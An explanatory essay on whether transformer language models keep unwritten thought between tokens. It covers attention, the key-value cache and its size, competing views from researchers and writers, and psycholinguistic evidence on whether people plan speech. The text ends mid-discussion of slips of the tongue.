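# Persistent Thought Between Tokens in Transformers and in Human Thinking

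## How a transformer gets from one token to the next

Persistent thought between tokens is content that a language model has not written down but that still affects the words it writes later. People disagree about whether language models have any. A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes each new token from the text so far. Many people conclude that nothing like a continuing thought can last from one token to the next. They think the model discards all its other work after producing each token, then starts again on the slightly longer text, whereas a person has a thought first and then finds words for it. The disagreement is partly about minds and partly about evidence, but much of it is about how the model works, which anyone can check.

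Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation. Before that, the usual choice was a recurrent network, which keeps a running state and updates it with each new word. That state is an obvious place for a lasting thought. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence because it forced training to go through a text step by step, which is slow. A transformer therefore has no running state, but it has another kind of memory, and whether the popular picture is right depends on how that memory works.

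### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from its first layer to its last. It produces a probability for every token that could come next. One example is the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). If we treat each word as one token, the text has eight tokens.

The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a vector, or long list of numbers, for each one. It first looks up the vector for each token in the text. The vector for "it" is the same wherever the word occurs, so at this stage it contains no information about chickens or roads. The network also needs word order, so the original design added a position signal to each vector. Many newer models instead rotate some of the later vectors by an angle that depends on position. Training sets all the numbers in the network (its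 weights), including those in the lookup table, and they do not change while the model writes.

The vectors then go up through a stack of layers, which can be pictured as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. In each column, a vector of fixed size travels upward, and every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far as the residual stream. A result from layer 5 is therefore still available at layer 50 unless a layer in between cancels it.

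The stream's contents change a great deal between the first layer and the last. According to Anthropic's interpretability paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and the prediction of the next token can be read from it at the last. For example, the column for "it" starts by representing that word and ends by representing a prediction of the word after it.

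Each layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on each column separately. It multiplies the column's vector by a matrix, sets the negative numbers to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The other part, attention, is the only place in the network where one column can affect another.

### Attention

If the example goes on "was too tired", then "it" is the chicken. If it goes on "was too wide", then "it" is the road. To continue sensibly, the column for "it" needs information from the columns for "chicken" and "road", and attention supplies it. In every column, three learned matrices turn the residual stream into three shorter vectors. The query is what a position uses to search the text before it. The key is what other positions' queries match against. The value is the content that gets passed along when the match is good. Vaswani and colleagues put the whole operation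 in one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables holding the queries, keys and values, with one row per position. The superscript $T$ swaps the rows and columns of $K$, so that $QK^{T}$ contains the raw match scores, which are the dot products of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and it is large when the vectors point the same way.

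$d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector. Dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger in magnitude because they add up more terms. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, so its typical size is $\sqrt{d_k}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a range where training works well.

Softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying by $V$ then gives a weighted average of the value vectors. If the column for "it" puts 67% of its weight on "chicken", most of that average comes from the value vector in the column for "chicken". After one more matrix multiplication, the network adds the result to the residual stream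 of "it".

In a model that writes from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The software enforces this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so a new word at the end of the text cannot change anything in the columns before it.

A layer runs many such operations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and different heads can pick up different relations between words.

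### Two tokens in a row

At the top of the last column, the network multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns those scores into probabilities. For example, "was" might get 70%, "had" 10%, and thousands of other tokens the rest. A small piece of code outside the network then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If the temperature setting is zero, the code always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy sampling.

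Suppose it picks "was". The text now has nine tokens, and a second forward pass begins. "Was" enters at the bottom of a new column as its vector from the lookup table. This vector would be the same if the probability of "was" had been 99% or 5% instead of 70%, and it does not record which other tokens were likely.

The popular picture is wrong because the new column also has attention. At each layer, it computes a query and compares it with the keys of all nine columns at that layer. The software stored the first eight sets of keys and values in the key-value cache during the first pass, so it does not have to compute them again. At layer 40, the column for "was" can read vectors derived from the layer 39 output of the column for "it". If the network had resolved "it" to the chicken by layer 30, the new column can pick up that result from layer 31 onward, even though the word "chicken" has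 not appeared a second time.

The computation that chose "was" took place in the column for "it", so the cache stores the resulting keys and values under "it". The model computes the keys and values for "was" only in the next pass, when "was" is the input.

After a token is sampled, the next pass doesn't receive the final vector, but it can use the keys and values from every layer below. The topmost of these are computed from the stream just one layer before the end. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on reasoning about chess, gives the common account, in which whatever the final vector represented beyond the chosen word, such as real doubt between two good continuations, is "discarded at the moment of decoding". This is right about the final vector but leaves out the keys and values.

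But information in the grid moves only rightward through attention and upward through the layers. The first 60 layers of every later column therefore can't use what the column for "it" computes at layer 60. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that written text is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. A model that needs its layer-60 result as a starting point for further work has to write it into a token and read it back in. For that reason, the paper describes chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, as a form of working memory.

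### Throwing the cache away

The cache only saves time. The software could delete it after every token, run all nine tokens through the network from scratch, and get the same keys and values back. The column for "it" depends only on the first eight tokens and the weights, and adding a ninth token changes neither.

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this and then tests it. Each key and value is a fixed function of the residual stream at its position, computed by rescaling the vector, multiplying it by a matrix and, for keys, rotating it by the position angle. Applying this layer by layer shows that the streams at any one level determine the probabilities for the next token. At the lowest level the streams are only the looked-up vectors of the tokens, so there the result means only that the text determines the probabilities. In the test, six models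 with 135 million to 4 billion parameters each generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, using greedy sampling. All six produced identical tokens both ways, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

Another of their experiments shows that the residual stream carries all the information about the prompt that passes from one layer to the next. They ran one small model on "What language is spoken in France?" and, at a single layer, replaced its residual streams with those from "What is the capital of Australia?". The model answered "Canberra" whichever of its 30 layers they chose for the swap.

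The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, which is small, but the argument does not depend on size. In Gemma 3-4B, most layers attend only to a recent stretch of text. When Qasim and colleagues recomputed without reproducing that rule, the model's score on a multiple-choice benchmark fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. The recomputation has to follow the same attention rule as the original computation, so the drop does not imply that Gemma's cache holds anything extra. In the plain 30-token test, Gemma matched too.

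Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Runs with and without the cache add numbers in different orders, so their outputs can differ. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the two on school mathematics problems and found that about 1% of tokens differed in 16-bit arithmetic in each of three models. None differed in the more precise 32-bit arithmetic. A single changed token can change the rest of an answer, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this affects models that reason at length the most.

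Rounding also explains why a commercial model can answer the same question differently at temperature zero. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, the main cause is that servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order of the sums. One user's text does not enter another's. The rounding errors are noise and do not give the model a place to store a thought.

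The cache is still of interest, even though it adds nothing to the text.

The question "what is 17 times 23?" fully determines the answer, 391, but someone still has to do the multiplication, and it is useful to keep the result. The cache similarly holds results that follow from the text but are not written in it.

### How much a token leaves behind

The sizes are easy to work out for a model with published dimensions. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives them for a version with 70 billion parameters: 80 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, 64 attention heads and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Each head works with vectors of 8,192 / 64 = 128 numbers. To save memory, groups of eight heads share one set of keys and values, which leaves 8 key-value heads per layer. Each token therefore adds to the cache

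$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 = 163{,}840$$

numbers, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Picking one token out of 128,000 takes at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| Product of one forward pass, per token | Size | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 8,192 numbers at each layer | Discarded |
| Queries | 8,192 numbers at each layer | Discarded |
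| Keys | 1,024 numbers at each layer | Kept in the cache |
| Values | 1,024 numbers at each layer | Kept in the cache |
| Output probabilities | 128,000 numbers | Discarded |
| Sampled token | At most 17 bits | Added to the text |

At 16 bits per number, the cache entry for one token is about 2.6 million bits, some 150,000 times the size of the token itself. Published comparisons usually give a smaller ratio because they measure something other than the cache entry. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares a token of about 15 bits with a single internal vector of 2,560 numbers, or 40,960 bits, and gets a ratio of roughly 2,700. The size of a token varies little between models. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) also gives about 17 bits, for a vocabulary of 150,000.

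These ratios are easy to overinterpret. The 17 bits are a maximum, and a token that the model was nearly certain to produce carries almost no information. The 2.6 million bits measure storage space, and anyone who has the text and the weights can regenerate all of them, so they add no information. They are also a compressed record, since each layer keeps 1,024 numbers of value vectors from a stream of 8,192. The calculation does show that the architecture has plenty of room to carry information between tokens, so the popular picture of a model squeezing its whole past through a 17-bit slot at every step is wrong. Experiments are needed to find out how much of that room a trained model uses for anything like a thought.

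### No private dice, and no time to think it over

The text determines the cache, so a model cannot use the cache to store a random choice that the text does not reveal. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) works through the example of Bulls and Cows, a game in which one player picks a secret number and scores the other's guesses. A correct digit counts as a bull if it is in the right place and a cow if it is not. If the secret is 4271, the guess 1234 earns one bull and two cows.

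Suppose a chat assistant is now the one with the secret. It says it has picked a number, and the user guesses. The probabilities for its reply depend only on the conversation so far, which is the same whether the "intended" number was 4271 or 8350. If the guess would score differently against those two numbers, the reply can't be right for both, and which one it fits isn't settled until the software samples the reply. An assistant could write the number down in hidden reasoning, but *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* notes that current systems drop that reasoning after each turn, so the number is gone before the next guess.

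A weaker sort of secret is still possible. The wording of the conversation might always produce internal vectors that favour 4271, and those vectors would stay in the cache from turn to turn. But the wording would then determine the number, so anyone who ran the same model on the same words would get 4271 again. The only random step is sampling a token, and the sampled token becomes part of the text.

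The other consequence is that the time between forward passes doesn't affect the output, because the network computes nothing during it. If a user takes an hour to reply, the cache sits unchanged in memory, or the server deletes it to make room and rebuilds it when the reply comes. Either way, rounding aside, the model's next token has the same probabilities as it would have had after one second. A person who puts down a crossword may find that an answer has occurred to them when they return to it. A transformer can make progress in the meantime only if someone keeps it running and producing tokens.

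### Three meanings of "persistent thought"

These mechanics pull apart three things that the phrase "persistent thought" can mean.

Persistent thought may mean activity that continues between one word and the next, like a tune going round in someone's head. A transformer has such activity during a forward pass but not between passes.

Persistent thought may mean that the network works something out once, stores the result and reads it later, as a person might consult a note. The key-value cache makes this possible at every layer and for every earlier token that the model can still attend to. The architecture doesn't guarantee that a given model stores anything interesting there, or that later tokens use it.

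Persistence may also mean keeping a state that can be updated, such as the score in a game or the position of the pieces on a board. The cache is less suited to this, because later tokens never change an existing entry, so a new score has to go into a new column next to the old one. A column can build on an earlier column's result only from a higher layer, so each update in a chain has to happen at a higher layer than the one before. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that the depth of the network therefore limits how long a model can keep such a state current, even in designs that run the same layers several times.

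## Three views of the difference

People who accept these mechanics disagree about what follows from them. Some think people and transformers differ deeply, because a person forms a thought and then finds words for it, while a transformer can carry its thinking forward only through the text. Others think a transformer's thought does carry over from one token to the next, inside the network. Still others doubt that people form the thought first, since they often begin a sentence without knowing how it will end, so the model may be less unusual than it looks.

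### Thinking first, then words

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of the view that the difference is deep. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that when a bilingual person explains a mathematical idea, the thinking behind the explanation is the same whether it comes out in French, Russian or English. Much other thinking, in his account, uses no words. A person manipulates a mental model of an object to picture a water bottle after a quarter turn, or to work out how to build something from wood. On this view, speech is one of several kinds of output, and "we plan our answer before we produce it".

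LeCun compared a language model to someone who is absorbed in a task when a visitor asks an easy question. The person replies without really thinking. In his view, a model answers everything this way, producing one token after another without planning the whole answer.

When his host asked about exceptions, LeCun acknowledged that puns depend on the language. He also said that when he writes a spicy post for social media, he first imagines the reaction he wants and then looks for words that will cause it, a process he described as "really close to language". So his claim covers a lot of human thought but not all of it. The bilingual example suggests that the thought does not depend on the choice of language. It does not show that the thought comes before the words, because a person could work out even a wordless thought while talking, in either language.

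In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun next points out that a transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token. The total for an answer depends on the size of the network and the number of tokens, so a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one if the answers are equally long. But people take longer over harder problems. A strong chess player can beat a beginner almost without thinking, but considers many options against an equal and plays better with more time.

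Since then, companies have trained models to write out long reasoning before they answer, and harder questions now tend to get more of it. The extra computation still comes one token at a time. Gamble's 2026 interview *AI for the Real World* quotes LeCun calling chain of thought "a very, very inefficient way" of pushing a next-token predictor towards reasoning. LeCun makes an exception for programming and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning is more or less the manipulation of symbols.

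He also has an argument about errors. Suppose each token has a small probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers, and that these errors are independent of one another. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens stays reasonable throughout is then

$$(1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1%, the formula $(1-e)^n$ puts the chance that an answer is still correct at about 37% after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500. The formula assumes that errors are independent. LeCun called this a very strong assumption, and it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Writers who choose an awkward word can usually rescue the sentence because they still have the point in mind. If a model carries anything similar from token to token, a bad token need not ruin the rest. The formula describes a system with no persistent thought, and someone still has to show that transformers fit that description.

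LeCun wants to replace the whole procedure. In the design he described in 2024, a network assigns a single number to any possible answer, near zero if the answer suits the question and large if it doesn't. The system searches abstract representations of answers for one with a low number, and a simple decoder then turns it into text. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun again says that search belongs in an abstract, continuous space and adds, "That is the way humans operate". He regards generating many token sequences and keeping the best one as a very primitive version of this.

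He has a commercial stake in the argument, since his company, AMI Labs, is building the alternative. In these interviews, his evidence about how people think is mostly introspection, which has some value, but people can be wrong about how their own minds work.

Michael Mozer, Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and Rosanne Liu of Google DeepMind locate the gap somewhere else. They say little about whether thought is wordless. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, their concern is whether the thinker keeps a state and revises it, and they write the human case as

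$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the mind at time $t$, $x_t$ is the latest sensory input, and $f$ is the rule that combines that input with the previous state. In a game of twenty questions, for example, each answer leaves the player with a smaller set of possibilities in mind. The player starts the next question from that set and doesn't need to go back over all the earlier answers. A transformer keeps the earlier answers and looks things up in them, rather than keeping a single set of possibilities that each new answer overwrites.

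A transformer could write its current state into its text and read it back, as reasoning models do. Mozer and colleagues call this a "cop out" for ordinary, automatic thinking. In a story where Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank, a reader immediately takes "bank" to mean the side of a river, and keeps that meaning in mind without having to put it into words. Mozer and colleagues think a good model of human thought should do the same without written notes.

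The argument requires only that people maintain a modest state that persists and changes with each new input, not that they keep perfect track of everything. Neither a person nor a machine could maintain probabilities for every possible state of the world, so people take shortcuts, such as settling on the one interpretation that fits best.

The popular image for this side comes from the film *Memento* (2000), whose hero cannot form new memories after an attack and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. Boaz Barak's *Memento and Large Language Models* (2023) compares him to a model that keeps what it learned up to a certain point but can't add to it afterwards. People in forum discussions apply the film to the much shorter gap between tokens. They say the transformer starts over before every token, processing its context window as if for the first time, with no memory of choosing the previous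 word and nothing carried over except the text.

### A thought that carries over inside the model

The best-known reply comes from an illustrated Twitter post by Janus, a pseudonymous AI alignment researcher. According to *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, from the news site Transformer, Janus has argued that information flows both up through the layers and across the tokens, so a model can in theory access its own earlier internal states. *A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026), an account of a discussion with Janus and two colleagues, presents the argument as an answer to people who say that a network without recurrence can't look back on its own processing.

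The post's supporters like to point out how many routes there are. Suppose that the column for one word contains a useful result, and that a column 40 positions later uses it 40 layers higher up. On the way, the information has to move up 40 times and to the right 40 times, in any order. It could climb first and then cross, or cross first and then climb, or do some of each, with the columns in between reading it, changing it and passing it on. For $n$ layers and $m$ positions, the number of possible orders is

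$$\binom{m+n}{n}$$

With 40 of each, that is about $10^{23}$. A later word can therefore receive an earlier result directly, as well as many reworked versions of it through the words in between.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the sampled token is the only connection between two forward passes, but a weaker one to Mozer and colleagues. The routes all share the same fixed-size vectors, so $10^{23}$ routes don't carry $10^{23}$ different thoughts. Also, none of the routes returns a high-level result to the lower layers.

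Having the wiring also doesn't mean that a model uses it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023), a post that GPT-4 largely drafted and janus endorsed, explains why training a model to predict the next token also pushes it to prepare for later ones. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error in predicting every token of a text. When the model gets a late token wrong, the correction passes back through attention to the earlier columns that the late one attended to. Training therefore pushes each column to produce keys and values that are useful to later columns.

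Most of the training pressure on a position's keys and values comes from later tokens. In a training text of 1,000 tokens, an average of about 500 later positions can read a given position's keys and values, while the position itself reads them only once.

If a text begins "The Eiffel Tower", the next word is very likely to be "is", which a model can predict without knowing where the tower stands. But a later word may well depend on the location, so it helps to look up Paris early and leave it in the cache. If a text poses a hard problem that the model must solve later, janus expects the model to work on it "in the back of its head" while producing the easy words in between. This is a fairly exact description of persistent thought as an ongoing project, and researchers can test it.

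In a comment under the post, Caspar Oesterheld illustrates the logic with a toy model that has three parts. A shared part reads the input, and two others use its output, one to predict the first token and one to predict the second. Training tunes the shared part for both predictions. If that part is small, training will sacrifice some accuracy on the first token when this helps enough with the second. With unlimited capacity, there would be no such tradeoff.

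In Oesterheld's model, training never rewards the part that predicts the first token for choosing a word that makes the second easier to predict, because in training the second prediction starts from the real text, whatever the model predicted first. So training on human writing teaches a model to prepare for later words in its hidden vectors, but not to leave useful hints for itself in the words it writes. Janus notes that this is less clear when developers train models on text that models wrote.

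The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that a next-token predictor need not think only about the next token. Many people assume it must, which he says confuses the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum is thinking about the sum rather than about sex.

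Alexander then compares next-token prediction to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience which holds that the brain learns by constantly predicting what the senses will deliver next and correcting itself when it is wrong. To predict what a tiger will do, it helps to know about tigers, so a brain that learns this way ends up with knowledge of tigers. Alexander thinks a language model gains its own knowledge of the world from next-token prediction in much the same way. If "next-token predictor" is a fair description of a model, then "next-sense-datum predictor" is an equally fair description of a person, and neither description explains what thinking consists of.

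Arguments that a model "only predicts" do seem to fail for this reason, but in his essay Alexander does not discuss the cache or try to show that anything lasts from token to token. A system could have rich knowledge of the world and still work out its view of the situation afresh for each token. He also accepts that brains and models run different algorithms and that some of the differences may be important. Keeping a state up to date could be one of them.

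### Is the cache memory, or just an optimization?

On forums, these two camps usually end up arguing about the key-value cache. One person writes that the model's working memory disappears after every token. Another disagrees, because the cache keeps a detailed record of earlier processing that the model reads for every new token. The first person answers that the cache is just an optimization. It saves the software from repeating identical calculations, and a transformer would write the same text without it.

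Both are right about how the transformer works, and much of their remaining disagreement is about what "memory" means. A transformer has a great deal of memory between tokens if the word includes earlier results that later steps use, but none if it means only information that nobody could recover from the text and the weights.

Still, "just an optimization" suggests more than it establishes. When the software recomputes the earlier columns, earlier thinking still feeds into later thinking, only at greater cost. With enough computing power, someone could simulate a person's brain in the same wasteful fashion, by replaying the whole day from breakfast before each new thought. If the replay were exact, the simulated person would go on thinking as usual, and it would be odd to conclude that this person had no memory of the morning. (The replay would need a record of everything that reached the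 brain that day, including random noise. A transformer's text is already such a record.)

The *Memento* comparison works poorly for gaps of one token, because a transformer that rereads its own text recomputes whatever it had worked out at each position, including whatever made it favour the next word. The man in the film has to guess from his note what he was thinking when he wrote it. The comparison works much better for the gap between two separate conversations, where the earlier text is gone as well.

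Agreeing on terms would not settle all of the forum dispute. One remaining disagreement concerns work that a layer does but doesn't pass on. The feed-forward part of a layer is usually several times wider inside than the residual stream it writes to, and later columns have no access to those inner numbers. One forum user imagined a network so large that a single layer computes a cure for cancer but leaves it out of its output because it is irrelevant to the next word. The network would then have to compute the cure again at the following token. The reply was that anything in the layer's output stays available to all later tokens, as do the inputs, so a later column can redo the rest. The complaint is then about wasted computation, and how much real models waste is a factual question.

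A transformer can also use an earlier conclusion only in layers above the one that produced it. Suppose layer 12 produces tentative evidence that a text is about politics, and the next word is a politician's name. In a brain, one would expect that evidence to be present already when the name arrives, and to speed up the political reading. In a transformer, the column for the name can use it only from layer 13 onward, so the network either detects politics separately at several levels or starts using the evidence one layer late. Over a long chain of such conclusions, this delay becomes the depth limit that worries Mozer and colleagues, and it remains even if the cache is called "memory".

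The last disagreement is about whether the model later uses what it has stored. Suppose a model reads the German word "Brot", represents it as "bread" at that position, and later uses that representation to write an English sentence. A researcher could test this by changing the stored vectors for "Brot", but not the text, and checking whether the English word changes. If it doesn't, the model must have been getting the meaning some other way. Both sides could agree on this experiment in advance, whatever they call the cache.

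### People improvise too

All of this assumes that people have a thought and then find words for it. The German writer Heinrich von Kleist questioned that around 1805, in an essay on how thoughts gradually take shape while one is speaking. He advised a friend who was stuck on a problem to talk about it to the next acquaintance he met, even if that person knew nothing about the subject. Kleist says he would sit for hours over a legal dispute or an algebra problem, get nowhere, then start explaining it to his sister and find the solution as he talked. Once he had begun a sentence, he had to find an end for it, and he would draw out his conjunctions and add unnecessary phrases to gain time.

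Kleist's main example is from the start of the French Revolution. In June 1789, the king's master of ceremonies asked the assembled deputies whether they had heard the order to disperse. The Count of Mirabeau answered that they had, and went on to declare that only bayonets would make them leave. Kleist is sure that Mirabeau had no idea of this defiant ending when he began, and found it as he spoke. Kleist adds that the twitch of an upper lip may have helped to bring down the old order in France.

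Kleist's story about Mirabeau is wonderful but poor evidence, since Kleist couldn't have known what was in Mirabeau's mind. His description of his own case is more useful, and it supports pure improvisation less than people who cite him tend to think. He says he starts with an obscure idea, distantly connected to what he is looking for, and that talking makes it clear. So he has an idea before he speaks, and it changes as he talks. Kleist also remarks that people who have thought something through beforehand sometimes express it badly.

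The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this kind of observation into a theory in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He criticized a standard model in the psychology of language, which Willem Levelt had worked out in detail. In that model, one part of the mind decides what to say and prepares a message that is not yet in words. Other parts then find the words and pronounce them. Dennett objected that nobody had explained the most important step, which is how the first part decides on the message. He suspected that the model relied on a little person inside the head who already knows what he means.

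Dennett proposed that many small processes in the brain produce words and fragments of phrases in parallel, and that these compete to get into the sentence. Some fit what the speaker is trying to do, and others just happen to be available. The speaker's aims influence the choice of words, but the available words can also change what gets said. No single message has to exist before the competition ends, and speakers sometimes learn what they think by hearing themselves say it. Dennett denies that a thought is complete before it is put into words, but his theory still requires a good deal of brain activity to continue between one word and the next.

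Nick Chater, a psychologist, extends the point beyond speech. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that the brain makes up beliefs and motives as it goes, one thought at a time, rather than looking them up in a hidden store. It does this so quickly that they seem to have been there all along. He compares people with characters in novels. A reader can wonder what Anna Karenina felt about something Tolstoy never mentions, but there is no answer to find. Chater thinks many questions about our own minds have no answer either. The assistant in the previous section says it has picked a secret number, but there is no fact about which one until it replies. On Chater's view, it would resemble a person asked for the motive behind a choice.

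Chater holds that people improvise each new thought by building on traces of earlier ones, much as a judge decides a new case by looking at precedents, so a person stays recognisably the same from day to day. Using these traces is quite close to a transformer reading its cache, except that a brain's traces also change the brain.

Elan Barenholtz, a cognitive psychologist at Florida Atlantic University, makes the strongest claim. He argues that human language is itself autoregressive, meaning that people produce each word from what came before, by the same general kind of process as a language model. Because models learned to write fluently from text alone, he concludes that the relations among words must be enough to produce language. He thinks language most likely has this structure because human brains generate it that way.

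But almost any sequence of words would let a good enough predictor do this, however its author produced it. The probability of a whole text always breaks down into a probability for each word given the words before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

This is a rule of probability and holds for every text, including one whose author planned every line in advance. Suppose one person silently decides between "Merry Christmas" and "Happy birthday" before speaking, while another says "Merry" or "Happy" at random and then adds the only word that fits. If both choose with equal probability, they will say each greeting equally often, and a listener won't be able to tell from their words which of them planned. So a model's success at continuing human text doesn't show whether the people who wrote it had a plan. The same rule counts against LeCun's inference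 that a model has no plan because it produces one word at a time.

A transformer resembles the second speaker whenever the word depends on sampling, because the random choice happens only when the word is produced. At a birthday party, the context already determines the phrase, and the model could have settled on "birthday" before it writes "Happy". To find out whether it has, researchers need to examine or change its vectors. For a human speaker, the evidence comes from timing, slips of the tongue and brain recordings.

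### Questions that could decide between them

The three positions are not strict rivals. One can consistently hold that models carry thoughts forward, that people improvise, and that people are nonetheless much better at revising a thought once they have it. The evidence can therefore favour different positions on different points. Few of the writers above have stated predictions in the form used in the table below, so most of the entries are what their arguments imply, or nearly imply.

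| Question | The gap is deep | Models carry thoughts forward | People improvise too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people have a thought before they have the words? | Yes, usually in a form that doesn't depend on the language | No commitment | Often only a vague idea, which speaking changes |
| How does a brain keep a thought going? | It maintains a state and updates it with each new input | No commitment | By competing activity (Dennett) or traces of earlier thoughts (Chater), with no finished message in store |
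| Can a model hold an unspoken thought across tokens? | Barely; the text does nearly all the work | Yes, and changing the stored vectors will change later words | Perhaps, to about the degree that people do |
| Can a model update what it holds without writing it down? | Only for a few steps, until it runs out of layers | Yes, within the limits of its depth | People also lose track quickly without notes |
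| Does a model settle what it will say before saying it? | No, it picks each word as it comes | Yes, when preparing early helps with later words | Sometimes, over short stretches, as in people |
| Is written reasoning the thinking itself? | Largely, because the model has no other place for long thinking | Only in part, since some of the work stays in the vectors | Often it is an account made up on the spot, as people's explanations are |
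| Does it help to reason in vectors instead of words? | Yes, if the model can also search or revise a state | Somewhat, since models already do part of their reasoning there | No commitment |

LeCun shares a column with Mozer and colleagues, but they would disagree about the last row. A model that passes vectors to itself instead of words would answer LeCun's objection to language but still lack the search that he thinks reasoning requires. Mozer and colleagues would judge the model by whether its vectors bring a result from the late layers back to the early layers at every step, which only some designs that reason in vectors do.

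## Whether people have a thought before they have the words

LeCun and Kleist both relied on what speaking felt like to them, and they formed different impressions. Psychologists have looked for better evidence by timing speakers to the millisecond, collecting slips of the tongue, tracking people's eyes and recording from inside their brains. There is good evidence that the meaning of a single word comes to mind before the word does, but only by a fraction of a second. Speakers usually have the gist of a whole sentence before they start and find many of the words as they go. How much they prepare depends partly on how rushed they are.

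### From a picture to a word

The model that Dennett criticized is still the usual starting point, and its most detailed part concerns single words. *A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999) divides the production of a word into stages that run in one direction. Someone naming a drawing of a cat first settles on a concept to express, called the message, which here is a cat rather than an animal or a pet.

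The speaker then selects an entry from a mental dictionary. Psychologists call this entry a lemma, and it holds the word's grammar but not its sound. The French lemma for a cat, for instance, includes the noun's masculine gender. Next the speaker retrieves the sounds, arranges them into syllables, plans the mouth movements and makes them.

Peter Indefrey and Levelt pooled the results of many experiments to estimate how long each step takes. *ERP topographic analyses from concept to articulation in word production studies* gives their figures for a speaker who starts talking about 600 milliseconds after the picture appears:

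| Step | Time after the picture appears |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the picture and settling on a concept | 0 to about 200 ms |
| Choosing the word | about 200 to 275 ms |
| Retrieving and arranging its sounds | about 275 to 450 ms |
| Preparing the mouth movements | about 450 to 600 ms |

On these figures, the speaker has the concept about 400 milliseconds before making a sound. If people finished each word before starting to prepare the next, they couldn't reach two words a second, but Levelt and colleagues put fluent conversation at two or three. So people must often be preparing later words while they say earlier ones.

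The exact numbers are less certain than a table suggests. Many people take longer than 600 milliseconds to name a picture, and some groups take more than a second. It is unclear which steps take longer in these cases. *Presurgical Language Mapping*, a review for surgeons trying to avoid damaging speech, also lists the reliance on pooled results as an uncertainty.

Researchers dispute the strict order too. People sometimes say "rat" when they mean "cat", and *Decoding words during sentence production* (Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that one-way models had trouble explaining why similar sounds should lead to such errors. Some newer recordings, including those in *Early Parallel Activation of Semantics and Phonology in Picture Naming*, suggest that a word's meaning and sound become active at about the same time. If so, there may be almost no time when a speaker has a familiar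 word's meaning but none of its sound. The speaker would still have both well before saying anything.

Picture naming has a more serious limitation for the dispute between LeCun and Kleist, because the speaker gets the thought from the picture. The experimenter has already chosen what the speaker will talk about, so these experiments can't show how a person decides what to say, which Dennett complained nobody had explained.

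More familiar evidence comes from the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which someone is sure they know a word but can't produce it. In 1966, Roger Brown and David McNeill induced this state in some students by reading them the definitions of rare words such as "sextant". Students in this state could often give the word's first letter or number of syllables. Later work found that Italian speakers could often give the grammatical gender of a noun they couldn't say, as one would expect if they had reached the lemma but not all of the sounds.

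Somebody in a tip-of-the-tongue state clearly has a meaning in mind and can immediately reject wrong suggestions. But Brown and McNeill's students got that meaning from a verbal definition. The experiment shows that people can have a thought without recalling the particular word for it. Other evidence is needed to determine whether they can have one without any language.

### How much of a sentence speakers plan

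Slips of the tongue are rare. Levelt (1993) cites a count of 86 wrong word choices and 105 other slips in 200,000 words of speech, or about one per thousand words. Slips are useful evidence because a word spoken too early must already have been available.

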